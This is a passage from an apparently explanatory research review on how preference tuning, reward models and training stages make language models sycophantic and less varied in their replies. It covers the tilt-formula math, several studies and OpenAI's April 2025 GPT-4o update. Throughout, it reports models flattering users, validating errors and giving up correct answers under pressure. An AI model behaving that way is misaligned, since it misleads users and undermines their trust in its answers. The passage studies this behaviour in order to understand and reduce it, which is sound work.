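When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the share changes by approximately β × p × (1 − p) × (the gap in average reward). Only the average rewards then matter, so agreement rises if its average reward is higher than that of correction. In the first case, β = 0.1 would give 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, a rise of about one percentage point.

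The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees, which is why a model that is already certain barely moves. Shapira and colleagues say that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. This is true in percentage points at moderate tilt, but the odds of agreement still change by the same factor. When the model almost always corrects the user, the rare agreeing reply becomes seven times as common at β = 4, and a strong enough tilt makes it common in absolute terms.

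In the third case, agreeing replies receive an average reward about 0.47 *lower* than corrections do, so tuning at β = 1 reduces agreement from 30% to 26%. At β = 2, however, agreement rises to 65%, because each of the rare high-reward replies has a weight of e⁶, about 403 times that of a correction. These replies, which might be unusually eloquent defences of the user's mistake, made up only three in 1,000 of the original replies. Shapira and colleagues work through the reverse case, where agreement receives a higher reward on average but a few excellent corrections receive the highest rewards, so weak tuning increases agreement and strong tuning reduces it. A developer who knows only the average rewards therefore can't be sure whether strong tuning will increase or reduce agreement.

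By the same arithmetic, even weak preferences in the voting data can shift a model's replies a lot. A 56% chance of winning, about the largest effect of any feature in the regression on HH-RLHF, corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. At β = 10, that gap turns an even split into 92% to 8%.

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem. Let U be a reply's rank in reward, expressed as the proportion of the starting model's replies that score no higher. Then

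change in the share of agreeing replies = N × Cov₀(A, U^(N−1)).

Best-of-N sampling makes agreement more common when the average of U^(N−1) is higher among agreeing replies than among corrections, where U is a reply's rank by score, scaled so that the highest is 1. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-ranked replies, so selection favours whichever kind of reply is overrepresented among them. For example, if 30% of replies agree, the rest are corrections, and every agreeing reply outscores every correction, best-of-4 returns an agreeing reply with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The probability is the same whether the agreeing replies score 0.01 or 0.5 higher, because only the order of the scores matters.

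### Whether real reward models behave this way

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used the factual questions from Sharma and colleagues in which the user suggests an answer or asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. The replies meant to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

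These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts, but the exceptions are numerous enough to matter. The measurement does have weaknesses. The two instructions produce different styles, and the team did not control for length or warmth, so a reward model might have favoured an encouraging tone rather than agreement. The list of prompts also includes a version in which the user suggests the *correct* answer. If those prompts were counted, some of the apparent bias towards agreement was a preference for correct answers.

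In a second experiment, they split the prompts by whether the reward model gave higher scores to replies that agreed with the user or to replies that didn't. They then drew N replies to each prompt from a different model, a version of Llama 3 after SFT, and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N). As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This is partly true by construction, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies, but the experiment does show that a bias measured on staged replies carries over to another model's ordinary replies. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

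Earlier results from Anthropic's own reward model were mixed. Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N to an earlier Claude, with N up to 32 and scores from the Claude 2 reward model. As N increased, the replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor feedback to the user's stated likes. Reinforcement learning made another model, with 52 billion parameters, more likely to tailor feedback and adopt wrong answers, but had no clear effect on how often it repeated users' mistakes about poems.

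The covariance result implies that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on which replies the starting model gives and how the reward model scores them. The two experiments with the Claude 2 reward model had different starting models and different training or selection procedures, so the same reward model can reduce sycophancy in one and increase it in the other.

Sharma and colleagues also found a simple way to improve the same reward model's scores. Before it scored a reply, they inserted an exchange in which the user asks for an honest answer and the assistant agrees to give one. Selecting replies by these scores consistently produced less sycophantic ones. The reward model could evidently identify the more truthful reply at least some of the time, but its ordinary scores gave truthfulness too little weight. The models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so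 the reward model wasn't the only source of the problem, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* attributes more of it to the earlier stages of training.

Unlike these experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed what the judge rewarded while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Their judge was a language model. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A second guide for each value favoured its opposite. The team then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on the scores from each guide.

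After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral guide. The gap between the first two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and about 3 after 1,000, as one would expect if training gradually increases the tilt. All 20 values had effects in the same direction, while 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The effect was still small, even though the 20 values were chosen to produce it.

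### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved a change to rewards based on user approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. The company combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up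 and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." This could happen even if the primary signal itself did not change. In an invented example, 30% of replies agree with a false claim, and the primary signal gives agreement 0.3 less reward than correction. Tuning on that signal alone at β = 4 reduces the share to 11%. Averaging it with a thumbs signal that gives agreement 0.5 more reward than correction produces a gap of 0.1 in favour of agreement, and the same tuning then raises the share from 30% to 39%.

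OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results. In an A/B test, where a small share of users got the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

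The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can rise when a model flatters people. A company that trains a model on approval is likely to miss this kind of fault if it also tests the model by measuring approval.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try models before release and to give long-term satisfaction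 more weight when using feedback.

The incident is good evidence that changes in training can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic within one update. OpenAI reported that restoring the old version brought back more balanced replies, which suggests that the update caused the problem, rather than a change in users or their questions. The incident is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things together. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses." It did not publish sycophancy rates for the two versions, or results from a model trained with every change except the new signal.

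Memory is one rival explanation. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. This happened without further training, so better use of memory could have made ChatGPT more agreeable even if its rewards had stayed the same.

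The incident also cannot show how much of the ordinary level of sycophancy comes from human approval. The thumbs ratings came from people judging replies to their own messages, but OpenAI does not say how much its primary signal relied on human raters. It says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update.

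## Why preference tuning concentrates probability on a few replies

Preference tuning can narrow the range of replies even to prompts that have nothing to do with agreement. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a model they had trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The doctor often had the same name (Dr. Amelia in both printed examples), though few raters would have had a preference about her name.

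Researchers attribute this narrowing to the training objective, the pooling of votes from raters who disagree, raters' preference for familiar text, and causes outside the preference objective. Several of these can affect the same model at once.

### Two replies under the tilt formula

The tilt formula makes a reply's tuned probability proportional to π₀ × exp(βr). Dividing the formula for reply a by the formula for reply b cancels the constant of proportionality. Taking logarithms then gives

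log(π(a) / π(b)) = log(π₀(a) / π₀(b)) + β × (r(a) − r(b)).

The tuned log-odds of two replies equal their starting log-odds plus β times their reward difference. No other reply affects the result.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw most of their conclusions from this identity. If two replies have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same for any β, so a reply that starts out 15 times as likely as another remains 15 times as likely. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) had already proved this for sets of equally good answers. If the rewards differ, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(β × the difference). In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, a gap of 0.1 at β = 1,000, which they call a common setting, multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more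 than 10⁴³.

The proof shows that the distribution that maximises the training objective can put almost all its probability on one kind of good reply. When it does, even a training run with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would collapse onto that kind of reply.

When the rarer of two good replies has the higher reward, β determines which is more likely after tuning. In one of the paper's examples, a common reply has a reward of 0.75, a rarer one has a reward of 1, and the common one is 6.7 times as likely before tuning. Under the identity, the two become equally likely at β ≈ 7.6. Each has at least a fifth of their combined probability only when β is between about 2 and 13. At β = 100, the rarer reply is about ten billion times as likely as the common one.

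*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that when a model can solve a problem by several strategies, they are unlikely to earn exactly equal rewards. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 88%. If training shifts probability between them without improving either, the gap in average reward is 0.02, and β = 1,000 multiplies the odds of the first strategy over the second by e²⁰, nearly 500 million. If training could instead pick out the successful attempts within each strategy, the formula would multiply those odds by only 0.90/0.88, or about 1.02.

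GX-Chen and colleagues also tested exactly tied rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, and anything else earned 0. All but one of the runs with ordinary training ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. Under the identity, equal rewards should leave the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged, which explains why training did not correct that preference but not why the runs collapsed to one number. Chance probably caused much of the collapse. A run that happens to draw more 1s reinforces them, draws still more, and eventually stops producing 2s.

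The loss of variety was much smaller when the team trained Qwen3-1.7B with a real reward model and ordinary chat prompts. They counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to test questions. The average fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety based on meaning fell by about an eighth, while one based on word sequences rose. So the ideal end point can be a poor predictor of how much variety a particular training run removes.

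### Whether reverse KL is to blame

A common explanation of mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), averages over the model's own replies. It penalises the model heavily for giving replies that have almost no probability under the target, but only lightly for leaving out some of the target's replies. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ π), averages over the target's replies, so it penalises omissions heavily. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering".

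Reverse KL does appear in preference tuning. Writing π* for the distribution given by the tilt formula, a few lines of algebra in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) show that

E[r] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀) = −(1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*) + a constant.

Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL to π*. This divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so if a model can represent π*, dropping one of the peaks of π* doesn't improve the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a target with two peaks. A single bell curve can't cover both well, and minimising reverse KL fits it to just one. A more flexible distribution, with a separate probability for each outcome, reproduces both peaks under either divergence. The main question is then whether π* has several peaks.

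Simply replacing the penalty with a forward KL does not help either. It changes the target distribution, but equally rewarded replies still keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, and the new target can also concentrate on one kind of reply.

Two other papers lend more support to the older explanation. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) observes that as β grows, the reward term dominates each update, so a model can lose variety while training toward a diverse target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the target exactly, so training must select among imperfect approximations. In an invented example, a varied model gives valid answers 95% of the time at a KL distance of 0.5 from the starting model, and a narrow one gives valid answers 99% of the time at a distance of 3. The narrow model scores higher on the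 objective when 0.04 × β exceeds 2.5, which means β above 62.5. The paper offers this mechanism as a qualitative prediction. A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve but doesn't match every target perfectly, so this effect could add to the concentration that the objective already favors.

Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The second explanation is more accurate, because without any penalty the optimum is a single highest-scoring reply. Slocum and colleagues' argument does make sense as a criticism of the penalty's design. The penalty combines a bonus for spreading probability out with a pull towards replies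 that the starting model already favoured, and developers cannot strengthen one without strengthening the other.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Reward gaps often come from divided opinion. If a share p of raters prefers reply a to reply b, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the identity gives

tuned odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^β.

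This is the central result of Slocum and colleagues, written in the notation used here. They give 10 to 100 as the typical range of β for RLHF and DPO. The table applies the formula to two replies that start out equally likely.

| Share of raters preferring reply a | Share of a after tuning, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | nearly 100% |
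| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

The model's replies match the votes only at β = 1. Slocum and colleagues also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other policies. If rewards matched these shares and the starting model had no preference, the tuned model would recommend a higher minimum wage 99% of the time at β = 5.

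They extend the argument to differences nobody cares about, such as the choice between two synonyms, and expect the tuned model to use one word nearly all the time. That requires a strong tilt or a clear preference. A 51% majority for one word gives it only a 60% share at β = 10, and a tie leaves the starting ratio unchanged.

The result also assumes that the votes reflect real differences of opinion, but some are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters of HH-RLHF and note that much of it is probably random noise. If 70% of raters pick the better answer to a factual question and 30% pick the worse one, users are better off with a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer. Favoring the majority this strongly is harmful when the minority wants a different kind of reply. The reward model is trained only on the votes, which don't distinguish the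 two cases.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side in everyday dilemmas that set one cultural value against another, such as individualism against collectivism. In some of the RLHF runs, they imitated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the questions. Across the setups they evaluated, the trained side came to dominate the replies to neutral prompts, including prompts on subjects left out of training.

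The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, and in most of these cases they no longer recognised which answer expressed that side. RLHF and DPO both caused these effects, and a larger β made the second effect worse. SFT on one-sided answers also caused them, although it uses no votes or KL penalty, so one-sided examples are enough to cause them.

### Preference collapse at a gentle tilt

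A weak tilt has the opposite problem. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider β = 1, where the reward alone would reproduce the raters' split. The tuned model's odds between two replies are its starting odds multiplied by the odds from the raters' votes, so it matches the raters only if it started with no preference. The paper mentions a model that prefers apples to oranges 90% to 10% when people prefer them 70% to 30%. At β = 1, a starting model that gave apples 79% would produce that 90% to 10% split.

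Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the tuned model all but ignores a minority's preference. If the starting model strongly favors one reply, the tuned model can even ignore a majority's preference. Suppose the starting model gives one of two replies 99% of their combined probability, and 80% of raters prefer the other. After tuning with β = 1, the common reply still has 96% of that probability. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias occurs even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and that replacing KL with any of a broad family of similar divergences does not remove it.

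To show that starting models are often this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues drew two replies to each prompt and compared the starting model's probabilities for them. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one reply very often had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This comparison probably overstates the danger to minority opinions, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token. A short reply can be millions of times as likely as a long one that expresses the same view, and Xiao and colleagues themselves suspect that length is a cause of the imbalance. To find out whether an *opinion* has disappeared, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the replies that express it.

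### Raters' taste for familiar text

The mechanisms so far can favour a common reply or a rare one, depending on the votes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a bias that always favours the common one. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust what is easy to read. If raters do the same, a reply will earn extra reward for being typical. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the logarithm of a reply's probability under a base model, and write the reward as

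r = r_true + α × log π₀ + noise,

where r_true is the reply's real merit and α the strength of typicality bias. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Since exp(β × α × log π₀) is the same as π₀ to the power αβ, the tilt formula becomes

π ∝ π₀ × π₀^(αβ) × exp(β × r_true) = π₀^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × r_true).

Among replies of equal merit, the last factor is the same, so tuning raises each starting probability to the power 1 + αβ and rescales. Any α above zero makes the power greater than 1. The effect resembles sampling at a low temperature, except that it applies to whole replies and training makes it permanent.

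Suppose a user asks for a gift idea and the starting model gives three equally good ideas with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Raising these probabilities to the power 2 gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46.

| | First idea | Second idea | Third idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, or tuned with no typicality bias | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Tuned, power 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Tuned, power 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

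The third idea was a sixth as common as the first, and squaring the probabilities makes it one thirty-sixth as common, although it is just as good.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. In other preference datasets, which had no separate correctness ratings, the base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

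This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect. However, equally correct answers can differ in quality, and part of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, to which base models also assign higher probability. The comparison in the other datasets is even weaker evidence, because a correct answer may be both better and more probable than a wrong one.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α = 0.57 from the average log-probability *per token*, but the formula uses the total for the whole reply. For a 200-token reply, the average is the total divided by 200, so the α in the formula should be 0.57/200. Taken at face value, the estimate then implies a power of only about 1.03 at β = 10, rather than the 6.7 that the uncorrected α would give, and 1.3 at β = 100. The measured bias therefore does not show that real training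 squares the probabilities of ideas, as the middle row of the table assumes.

The power formula also assumes that preference tuning starts from the base model. It usually starts after SFT, and the bias then favours replies that were typical of the base model, even if SFT had made them less common.

### What DPO does with rejected replies

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but its updates can narrow the model's distribution along the way. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues introduced depends on how much the probability of the preferred reply has grown relative to that of the rejected one, so the preferred reply doesn't have to become more common. If both replies begin at 10%, and training cuts the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%, their ratio rises from 1 to 10. The 14.5 percentage points they lost go to replies that nobody compared.

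When preference tuning makes a token in a rejected reply less likely, the probability it loses tends to go to the token that was already most likely. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises each of the other scores in proportion to its token's current probability. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the rejected reply contains the third. A step of size 1 changes the scores by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, and the probabilities become 71%, 26% and 3%. The first token was twice as likely as the second and is now 2.7 times as likely, though no rater had compared them.

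The matching step for the preferred reply cancels this side effect only up to the point where the two replies diverge. The effect reverses if the rejected token is the most likely one, because pushing it down then spreads probability among the others. DPO should therefore narrow a model's distribution most when the rejected replies are ones it would rarely have written. This can easily happen when developers collect replies from a pool of other models, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3. This calculation covers one step with everything else held fixed, so it gives the direction of the effect but little information about its size over a full training run.

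Most comparisons have only one vote, so the loss for those pairs keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens. A model that could fit every pair perfectly would drive the probability of the rejected replies towards zero at any β. In practice, the gradient from each pair shrinks as the gap grows, and developers stop training long before the probabilities get that low.

### What the chat template triggers

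Chat software wraps the user's words in a template, with special markers that show where each turn starts and who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the replies of five instruction-tuned models to the same requests with and without this template, keeping the sampling settings the same. The requests covered nine tasks, such as finishing a story or recommending a book. Replies varied more without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of stories, removing it raised the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B's replies from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, a model wrote 1,024 random news headlines. They were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but covered sport, health, politics and other topics without it.

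(For the news, travel and book tasks, the paper defines a score that cannot exceed 1 and then reports values above 4. The published numbers must come from a different formula, though the direction of the comparison may still hold.)

Even without the template's special markers, plain labels for the user and the assistant reduced variety, though by less than the full template. With the template, the models had fewer plausible options for each next token, and raising the temperature restored less variety than it did without one. The models seem to have learned during training to write more narrowly whenever the text looks like a chat. One of the five models, Tülu 3 8B, had been through SFT but not preference tuning and showed the same effect, so the preference objective cannot be the only cause.

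Some of the extra variety without a template may come from worse replies. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24% when they removed the template. But when they fine-tuned the same Llama model on plain instructions instead, it scored 44% and gave more varied replies than the templated version on eight of the nine tasks. The template can therefore reduce variety without making the model more capable.

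### When the narrowing favours agreement

Concentrating probability makes a model more sycophantic only if agreeable replies gain probability. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues gives the exact condition on the reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. Tuning at β = 10 then makes it agree 98% of the time. If 60% prefer the correction instead, the same tuning makes it correct the user 98% of the time, so it becomes less sycophantic while losing just as much variety. Both preferences occur in real votes. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's raters leaned towards agreement, while Community Alignment's leaned slightly away from it.

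Typicality bias makes the most common individual replies more likely, even when they belong to a kind of reply that is less common overall. Suppose a starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, always with the same stock sentence, and corrects it 70% of the time in seven equally likely ways. Raising each reply's probability to the power 2 gives the stock sentence a weight of 0.09 and the seven corrections a combined weight of 7 × 0.01 = 0.07, so agreement rises from 30% to 56%. If the agreeing replies were as varied as the corrections, with three wordings at 10% each, agreement would stay at 30%. Raters who don't favour flattery could therefore make a model more sycophantic if agreement is more formulaic than correction. The effect of DPO also depends on the data, and it will push a model towards agreement if blunt corrections are common among the rejected replies.

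Many requests give the model nothing to agree with. A model that always outputs 1, names every doctor Amelia or writes only science headlines is repetitive without deferring to anyone. A model could also always take the user's side and still give varied replies. This would happen if every agreeing reply earned the same high reward and every correction a low one, because tuning would then remove the corrections without changing the relative probabilities of the agreeing replies.

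## The training stages at which agreement appears and variety is lost

Preference tuning can explain a model's sycophancy or repetitiveness only if the trait was weaker before tuning. To check this, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage, but few developers release them. The evidence therefore comes from a handful of open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters.

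### Sycophancy scores stage by stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests the checkpoints of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion). It uses SycEval's rebuttals, the opinion questions of Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT's requests for advice. For SycEval, it counts only cases in which the model's first answer was right. The opinion score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.

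| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer dropped for a wrong one (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
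| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT average) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Social sycophancy rose sharply at SFT in all three models, mostly because they began to validate users and avoid direct guidance. The base models already accepted most of the doubtful assumptions in users' questions.

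The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratio includes whatever the base model already had. By the same measure, Olmo 3's base model had 88% of the opinion score it reached after preference tuning. The changes in percentage points are better evidence, and they support the paper's main claim for these three models, with some exceptions.

The largest exception is Olmo 3's opinion score. It rose by 8.0 points at SFT, 2.2 at preference tuning, and 11.7 (from 81.8% to 93.5%) during the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The final stage therefore accounts for more than half of the total increase. On political questions alone, it raised agreement from 75% to 93%. The number of answers clear enough to score hardly changed, so a shift in which answers the judge discarded can't explain the rise. It is not obvious why rewards for checkable results should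 make a model side with a user's politics. The result is evidence against preference tuning as the main cause, and against the idea that a model's sycophancy is mostly settled by the end of SFT.

Near the top of a scale, a small change in percentage points can also be a large change in odds. Preference tuning raised Tülu 3's opinion score by 7.2 points, from 84.8% to 92.0%, which roughly doubled the odds of agreement from about 5.6:1 to 11.5:1.

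The averages also hide some large changes. On the Reddit posts whose authors were at fault, preference tuning raised the rate at which Olmo 3 avoided direct guidance by 18 points and lowered the rate at which it accepted the author's framing by 17 points. The ELEPHANT average in the table includes neither figure. Olmo 3's SycEval score combines mathematics, where it rose from 46.9% after SFT to 60.6% in the final model, and medical questions, where it fell from 86.7% to 81.6%.

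### Tracing sycophancy to the training data

To find out which data might be responsible, the team computed a sycophancy direction in each final model's activations. They used 450 opinion questions with two lettered answers, and compared the letter that agreed with the user with the letter that did not. They then ran samples of the training data through the model and measured each example's projection, which is how far its average activations lay along this direction, with zero set at the average training example.

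SFT data and preference data had similar average projections, at 0.025 for both in SmolLM3, 0.052 and 0.066 respectively in Olmo 3, and 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu 3. But training used far more SFT examples than preference pairs, 7 times as many for Tülu 3 and 43 times as many for SmolLM3. In all three models, the four datasets with the highest projections were SFT datasets. The team concludes that exposure to sycophancy may be greatest during SFT.

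The direction seems to pick up named people and cheerful words as well as deference, so a high projection does not show that an example teaches sycophancy. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of math word problems. In a typical one, a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and weighs his own herd, and the reply sets out the calculation without flattering anyone. SmolLM3's highest-scoring dataset contains summaries of messages, such as one in which Michael is pleased with the progress on a project.

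Tests of the direction gave mixed results. The team added it to the activations while the models answered 20 prompts that invited flattery, and a judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in Olmo 3. On the opinion questions, adding the direction made SmolLM3 less likely to pick the user's side, apparently because it pushed the model towards "Agree" even when the user disagreed with the statement. The ranking of datasets was also unstable for Tülu 3. When the team repeated the analysis with the base model and its own direction, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the original, compared with 0.91 for Olmo 3.

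Counting examples is also inadequate because DPO learns from the contrast within each pair. A preference dataset with an average projection of zero could still push a model along the direction if its preferred replies scored higher than its rejected ones. Preferred replies did score higher in all three models. The team calls the projections suggestive rather than causal. Testing causation would require retraining a model without the high-scoring datasets and checking whether it became less sycophantic.

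Even that test would not settle whether human approval causes the sycophancy. Other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that those models had already been preference-tuned. If human votes made GPT-4 agreeable and a smaller model imitated GPT-4's replies, the smaller model's sycophancy would appear at SFT but originate in those votes. The preference stage in these models also relied heavily on judgements by language models, such as GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3. The study is therefore good evidence about the stage at which sycophancy entered three small models, but much weaker evidence about the effect of human preferences, the subject of its title.

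### Why a changed answer mixes influence with firmness

Most tests of capitulation count how often the model changes its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that this count mixes how much a claim influences the model with how strongly the model preferred its answer beforehand. They tested 13 checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without an added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each answer letter directly from the model.

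The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, in log-probability:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The push is the amount by which the added sentence reduces this lead:

push = gap without the sentence − gap with it.

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most likely one, so the push must be at least as large as the original gap. Each unit of push multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by e, or about 2.7.

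In an invented example, a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a gap in log probability of log 3, or 1.1. After tuning, the model gives them 98% and 0.5%, a gap of 5.3. A user then suggests the wrong answer, which lowers the gap by 2 in the base model and by 3 in the tuned one.

| | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.1 | 2 | −0.9 | Flips to the wrong answer |
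| Tuned model | 5.3 | 3 | 2.3 | Keeps the right answer |

The suggestion influenced the tuned model more, but that model would score as less sycophantic on a test that counts flips. Its larger gap would also make a wrong answer harder to correct.

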